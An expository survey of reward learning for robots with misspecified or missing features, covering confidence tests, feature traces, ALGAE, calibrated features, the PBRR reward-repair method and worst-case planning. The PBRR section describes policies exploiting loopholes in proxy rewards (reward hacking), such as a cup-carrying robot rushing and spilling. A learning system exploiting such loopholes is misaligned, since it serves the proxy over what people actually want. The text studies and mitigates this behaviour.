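*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a test for robots that people correct by hand. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and the only feature in its reward is the cup's height above the table. A person pushes the arm sideways, away from their body, and accidentally lowers the cup slightly. A standard learner infers that the person wants the cup lower and carries it lower for the rest of the task.

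The test compares the person's effort with the effort that the same change required. A push straight down would have lowered the arm by the same amount with less force, so the person probably wanted something else. Let $u$ be the push, measured as $k$ joint torques, and let $u^*$ be the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot then estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

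In the model of human behaviour, $\beta$ measures how closely people's actions follow the robot's reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the robot interprets their actions as random. For an arm with seven joints and a push with $\|u\|^2 = 10$, the estimate of $\beta$ is 3.5 if the smallest adequate push has a squared size of 9, but 0.39 if it has a squared size of 1.

To interpret these values, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular property of the arm's movement, so they knew which features each person meant to change. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ with and without that feature in the robot's feature set, and the estimates were significantly higher with it. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a learner that treated every push as reliable would have learned something false.

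The robot uses these recorded pushes to work out the probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, and scales its learning accordingly:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\, p\,\big(\phi(\text{pushed}) - \phi(\text{original})\big)$$

A higher weight here penalizes a feature more, so the robot lowers the weight on any feature that the push increased. The number $\alpha$ sets the step size. At $p = 1$ this is the standard update, and at $p = 0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

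In a user study, 12 people corrected either the height of a cup or its angle, with and without the relevant feature in the robot's feature set. When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones than the standard update did, but the two methods didn't differ significantly when the feature was present.

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

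### Missed errors and false alarms

In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues extended the test to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. After every demonstration, the robot updates the probability of each of many combinations of feature weights and values of $\beta$. It keeps the weight vector at length 1, because doubling all the weights would otherwise have the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If the most probable values of $\beta$ are low for every set of weights, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

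Twelve people demonstrated to a robot how to move a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for all weights.

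The result changed when people started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and from one such path the robot confidently inferred that the demonstrator was trying to avoid the laptop. When other people took a shorter path past the laptop, the robot's confidence stayed low. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced the false confidence but left some extra probability on the laptop explanation.

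This test therefore fails to detect a missing feature that is correlated with an included one, much as in the probit example. More demonstrations help only if some of them break the correlation. If the laptop is always next to the person, every safe path will avoid both.

The test can also give a false alarm when no feature is missing. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked like a poor attempt to follow this feature. One person's demonstration didn't clearly identify the right weights, although all 12 together did. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence could mean either that a feature is missing or that the model of how people behave is wrong.

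### Checking a set of comparisons

Low confidence is a less reliable signal when people give comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, $\beta$ multiplies the difference in reward. With a single feature whose weight is fixed at +1 or −1, $\beta$ equals the absolute value of the ordinary fitted weight. The cup robot's speed weight was −0.80 when people compared A, B and C, and +0.80 when they compared D, A and B. So $\beta$ is 0.80 both times, although speed predicts the second set of answers well and the first set badly.

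A more direct check is to fit a second model that scores each behaviour separately and see whether it predicts the answers much better. For A, B and C, a standard likelihood-ratio test at the 5% significance level has a 95% chance of detecting the problem with roughly 50 answers. For D, A and B, it takes about 2,300. The second set also led the robot to rush, so passing this check with a few hundred answers would be little reassurance.

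This also requires the same trajectories to appear in multiple comparisons. If each appears in only one, a model with a separate score for each trajectory can fit any set of answers perfectly, so its good fit is uninformative.

### Features that people neglected while teaching

Underspecification occurs when a person neglects a listed feature while teaching. Merker and colleagues address it by identifying the neglected features and then asking questions about them. The robot starts with demonstrations and a list of candidate features. Methods from the researchers' earlier work sort the features into three groups, using the variance in the demonstrations to identify neglected features and a language model to filter out irrelevant ones.

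The robot then adjusts its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-covered features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Without this adjustment, careless demonstrations could leave the robot wrongly confident about, say, how close it may come to a person, and its first few questions would only undo that belief. After the adjustment, most of the uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the most informative question compares two trajectories that differ in those features.

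In two simulated scenes with one or two neglected features, Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest. On average across all settings, the adjusted beliefs improved this true reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features improved it less, so much of the improvement came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones. But when the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, discarding the evidence about it gave the robot a worse starting reward, and it needed answers to its questions to recover.

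The robot can also tell people which feature to focus on when they answer. In a study with 12 participants, the adjusted beliefs and these explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct classification of features, so the study tested its questions but not its ability to find neglected features.

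Answers that focus on one neglected feature don't show how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one such feature, the benefit of the explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was likewise unsure how much priority to give the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they leave this to future work.

The robot also can't direct a question at a relevant feature that isn't on its candidate list.

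### Teaching a new feature by hand

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed feature expansive reward learning (FERL) to handle missing features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, they ask a person for feature traces, which are movements from states where the missing feature is strong to states where it is weak. For example, to teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm over the laptop and then moves it away.

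A trace of 20 states provides 190 comparisons, because each state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A neural network learns a function that fits these orderings, and the robot adds this function to its feature set and refits the weights. In tests with a robot arm, rewards built this way needed less data and generalised better than rewards that a neural network learned from whole demonstrations.

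The person has to know what is missing and be able to show it. Tilting a cup from sideways to upright is easy to demonstrate, but a trace of positions is a poor way to teach jerkiness, which depends on how the arm's speed changes. A trace also ranks the states but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. A cup 10 centimetres from the laptop might be slightly worse than one at 20 centimetres, or it might be unacceptable.

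### Learning a feature from ordinary comparisons

Katz and colleagues add a learned feature to the four hand-written ones for their simulated car, so nobody has to identify what is missing. The new feature is the output of a small neural network whose inputs are the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from another car. Training adjusts the network and the weights on all five features together so that the reward predicts the driver's choices.

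Each of 15 drivers answered 100 questions to train and select the networks, and another 75 to test them. The learned feature improved accuracy for 14 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. It didn't improve accuracy for the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. The best trajectories were nearly identical for all but one driver when only the hand-written features were used. Adding the learned feature made the trajectories vary between drivers, and they stayed safe for everyone except the driver whose accuracy hadn't improved.

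These results show that a hand-written feature list can leave out something that people's existing answers reveal. Katz and colleagues judged the new trajectories by inspection and didn't ask the drivers to compare them, so the results don't establish that drivers would prefer them. The questions also came from trajectories optimised for the hand-written features, so they may have missed situations where another property mattered.

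The network also had incomplete inputs. It received only the distance to the other car, so it couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind. When the researchers added an input that helps to tell these situations apart, the feature they learned for one driver showed a preference for being ahead. Without that input, no number of answers could have revealed the preference. With this method, the designer therefore has to choose the network's inputs instead of the features, which is easier because an input doesn't need the right functional form.

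### Letting a language model suggest the feature

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose features missing from the reward. The method, ALGAE, first finds the trajectory the robot's current reward ranks highest. It gives the language model this trajectory, a human demonstration, and a description of the task and surroundings, and prompts it for the single feature that explains why the demonstration is better. The language model then writes code to compute that feature. ALGAE adds the feature to the list, refits the weights to the demonstrations, and repeats if the robot's behaviour still doesn't match them.

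The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on simulated mazes and a robot arm carrying coffee. This table shows the arm's results when it had to reach new goals. A score of 1 matches the best trajectory under the true reward, and 0 matches the worst:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Reward learned from raw states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
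| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Cup orientation | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

ALGAE's advantage is clearest for the laptop. For the distance to the person, it did about as well as a language model that chose the features and weights without seeing any demonstrations. Each result covers only three random seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain. When two features were missing, ALGAE's score improved as it added them one at a time. The language models that had to list all the features at once tended to include irrelevant ones.

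The simulations also made it easier to know when to stop, because ALGAE compared the robot's trajectory with the demonstration using the true features, including the one it was supposed to discover. In practice nobody has those features, so a person would have to judge whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable, as Peng and colleagues suggest. Without that judgement, ALGAE might stop too early if the robot's incomplete features happened to match in both trajectories.

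The guess also depends on the language model's prior knowledge. Its instructions for the arm gave strong hints about what could matter, because they listed the positions of the person and the laptop and mentioned that the fragile cup might slip. The model might miss an unusual personal preference, such as keeping the cup away from a particular chair because a cat sleeps there. It also can't write code for a property that isn't in the recorded data.

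### Features whose importance depends on context

A feature can be on the list and accurately measured, but matter more in some situations than in others. Suppose spilling hot coffee is ten times as bad as spilling lukewarm coffee. The true reward might be $s - 2ct$, where $c$ is 2 for hot coffee and 0.2 for lukewarm coffee. Brisk walking then earns the most reward with hot coffee (1.2, against −5 for rushing), and rushing earns the most with lukewarm coffee (2.2, against 1.92 for brisk walking). A robot that learned a single weight on $t$ from lukewarm coffee would also rush with hot coffee.

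Calibrated features separate how much a person dislikes spills in general from how serious a spill is in a given context. The robot learns the multiplier $c$ as a function of the context and uses $ct$ as the feature. People can teach it the multiplier by comparing situations only by how serious the spill is, ignoring speed. The weight of −2 then applies to every context, so the person doesn't have to teach a new reward for each drink.

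This method corrects a feature with the wrong functional form but can't supply a missing one. The robot can't multiply spill risk if it isn't in the feature set, and it can't choose the right multiplier if it can't sense the coffee's temperature.

### Adding a correction to a faulty reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). PBRR learns a correction $g$ and adds it to a hand-written proxy reward, rather than trying to name the missing feature. It also needs a reference policy, which can be a simple rule or an earlier policy and doesn't have to be very good.

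PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare its trajectories with those of the reference policy. If the reward has a loophole, the trained policy will probably exploit it, and the comparison will reveal the problem. PBRR then updates its correction to the reward and trains a new policy. Optimisation does a lot of damage when the proxy is uncorrected, but PBRR uses it to find the proxy's worst errors.

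The correction minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat R + g) + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second discourages changes to the rewards of trajectories in pairs that the original proxy $\hat R$ already ranked as people did. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. The learner could fix such a pair by raising the better trajectory's reward or lowering the worse one's, and this term favours the latter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most proxy rewards fail by scoring bad behaviour too highly. They reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over time in case this assumption is wrong.

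Suppose the cup robot's proxy reward is its speed, so it rushes. The reference policy walks slowly, and 88% of people prefer that to rushing. A correction of −4 reproduces this percentage by lowering the reward for rushing from 3 to −1. The robot's best option is now brisk walking, with a reward of 2, and this is also the best behaviour under the true reward. PBRR needed to correct only one behaviour, even though the proxy still slightly overrates brisk walking.

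This repair works without a spill sensor because rushing is the only behaviour with a speed of 3. The correction penalises that speed but contains no information about spills, so the corrected reward would still favour brisk walking even if the cup were so full that brisk walking spilled coffee.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative on a set of simulated tasks known for exploitable rewards. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good policies than methods that learned a reward from scratch. A Bradley-Terry model of the true reward answered the comparisons, so the tests don't show how well PBRR works when people overlook a problem or answer inconsistently.

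The paper also proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, a variant of PBRR has a total shortfall within a constant factor of an earlier method's guarantee. The proof assumes that the true return is linear in known trajectory features, so the guarantee doesn't cover unlisted features. The practical version may still help with those, as it does for the cup robot.

The repair methods ask people for different things:

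| Method | What people supply | What changes | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Movements that show the missing feature | A new feature and the weights | A property nobody identifies or can show |
| Learned neural feature | Ordinary comparisons | A new feature and the weights | A property absent from the network's inputs |
| ALGAE | Demonstrations and a task description | Named features and the weights | A preference the language model doesn't guess |
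| Calibrated features | Comparisons across contexts | The scale of an existing feature | A missing feature or a context the robot can't sense |
| PBRR | A proxy reward, a reference policy and comparisons | A correction to the reward | An exploit the comparisons don't reveal, or one the correction's inputs can't distinguish |

ALGAE lets an engineer read the new feature's name and code before the robot uses it. A neural feature or correction is harder to inspect, but it can represent a preference that people can't put into words.

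### Planning for the worst candidate reward

Even with a good feature set, a few comparisons may leave several rewards plausible. A cautious robot can choose the policy whose worst result under any of them is best:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards consistent with people's feedback. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a reward, so the designer also has to choose a reference behaviour that scores zero under every reward in $\mathcal{R}$. For the cup robot, standing still is a natural choice.

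Suppose the robot knows that the weight on speed is 1 but isn't sure of the weight on spill risk. It gives 95% probability to a weight of −0.2 and 5% to a weight of −4. On average, rushing is worth 2.22 and brisk walking 1.92, so a robot that maximises the average rushes. In the worst case, a weight of −4, rushing is worth −5, brisk walking 1.2 and slow walking 1, so a cautious robot walks briskly. It gives up a little average reward to avoid a small chance of a very bad result.

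This protection depends on having at least one candidate that penalises spills. Suppose speed is the only feature and people have compared only A and B, leaving candidate weights on speed between 0.3 and 0.9. Rushing is best even under the lowest weight, so the cautious robot rushes and gets a true reward of −1. If the candidates also include a negative weight, the cautious robot stands still. It never chooses to walk, because its worst-case reward is always the lowest weight multiplied by the speed.

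A different rule for combining the candidate rewards can't solve this in general. Suppose the robot makes two runs at the same speed, holding the cup level in one and letting it swing in the other. Every speed-only reward gives both runs the same score. The runs therefore have the same average, worst case and shortfall from the best available score, so the robot has no reason to prefer the level cup.

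A designer could add candidate reward functions that include a penalty for some unknown property. But if that penalty can be large and apply to any movement, every movement has a terrible worst case, so the robot stands still. To let it move, the designer has to limit where the penalty applies, for example by assuming it is small for behaviour people have already watched and approved. That brings back a preference for familiar behaviour, and the robot can do something new only after people have judged it.
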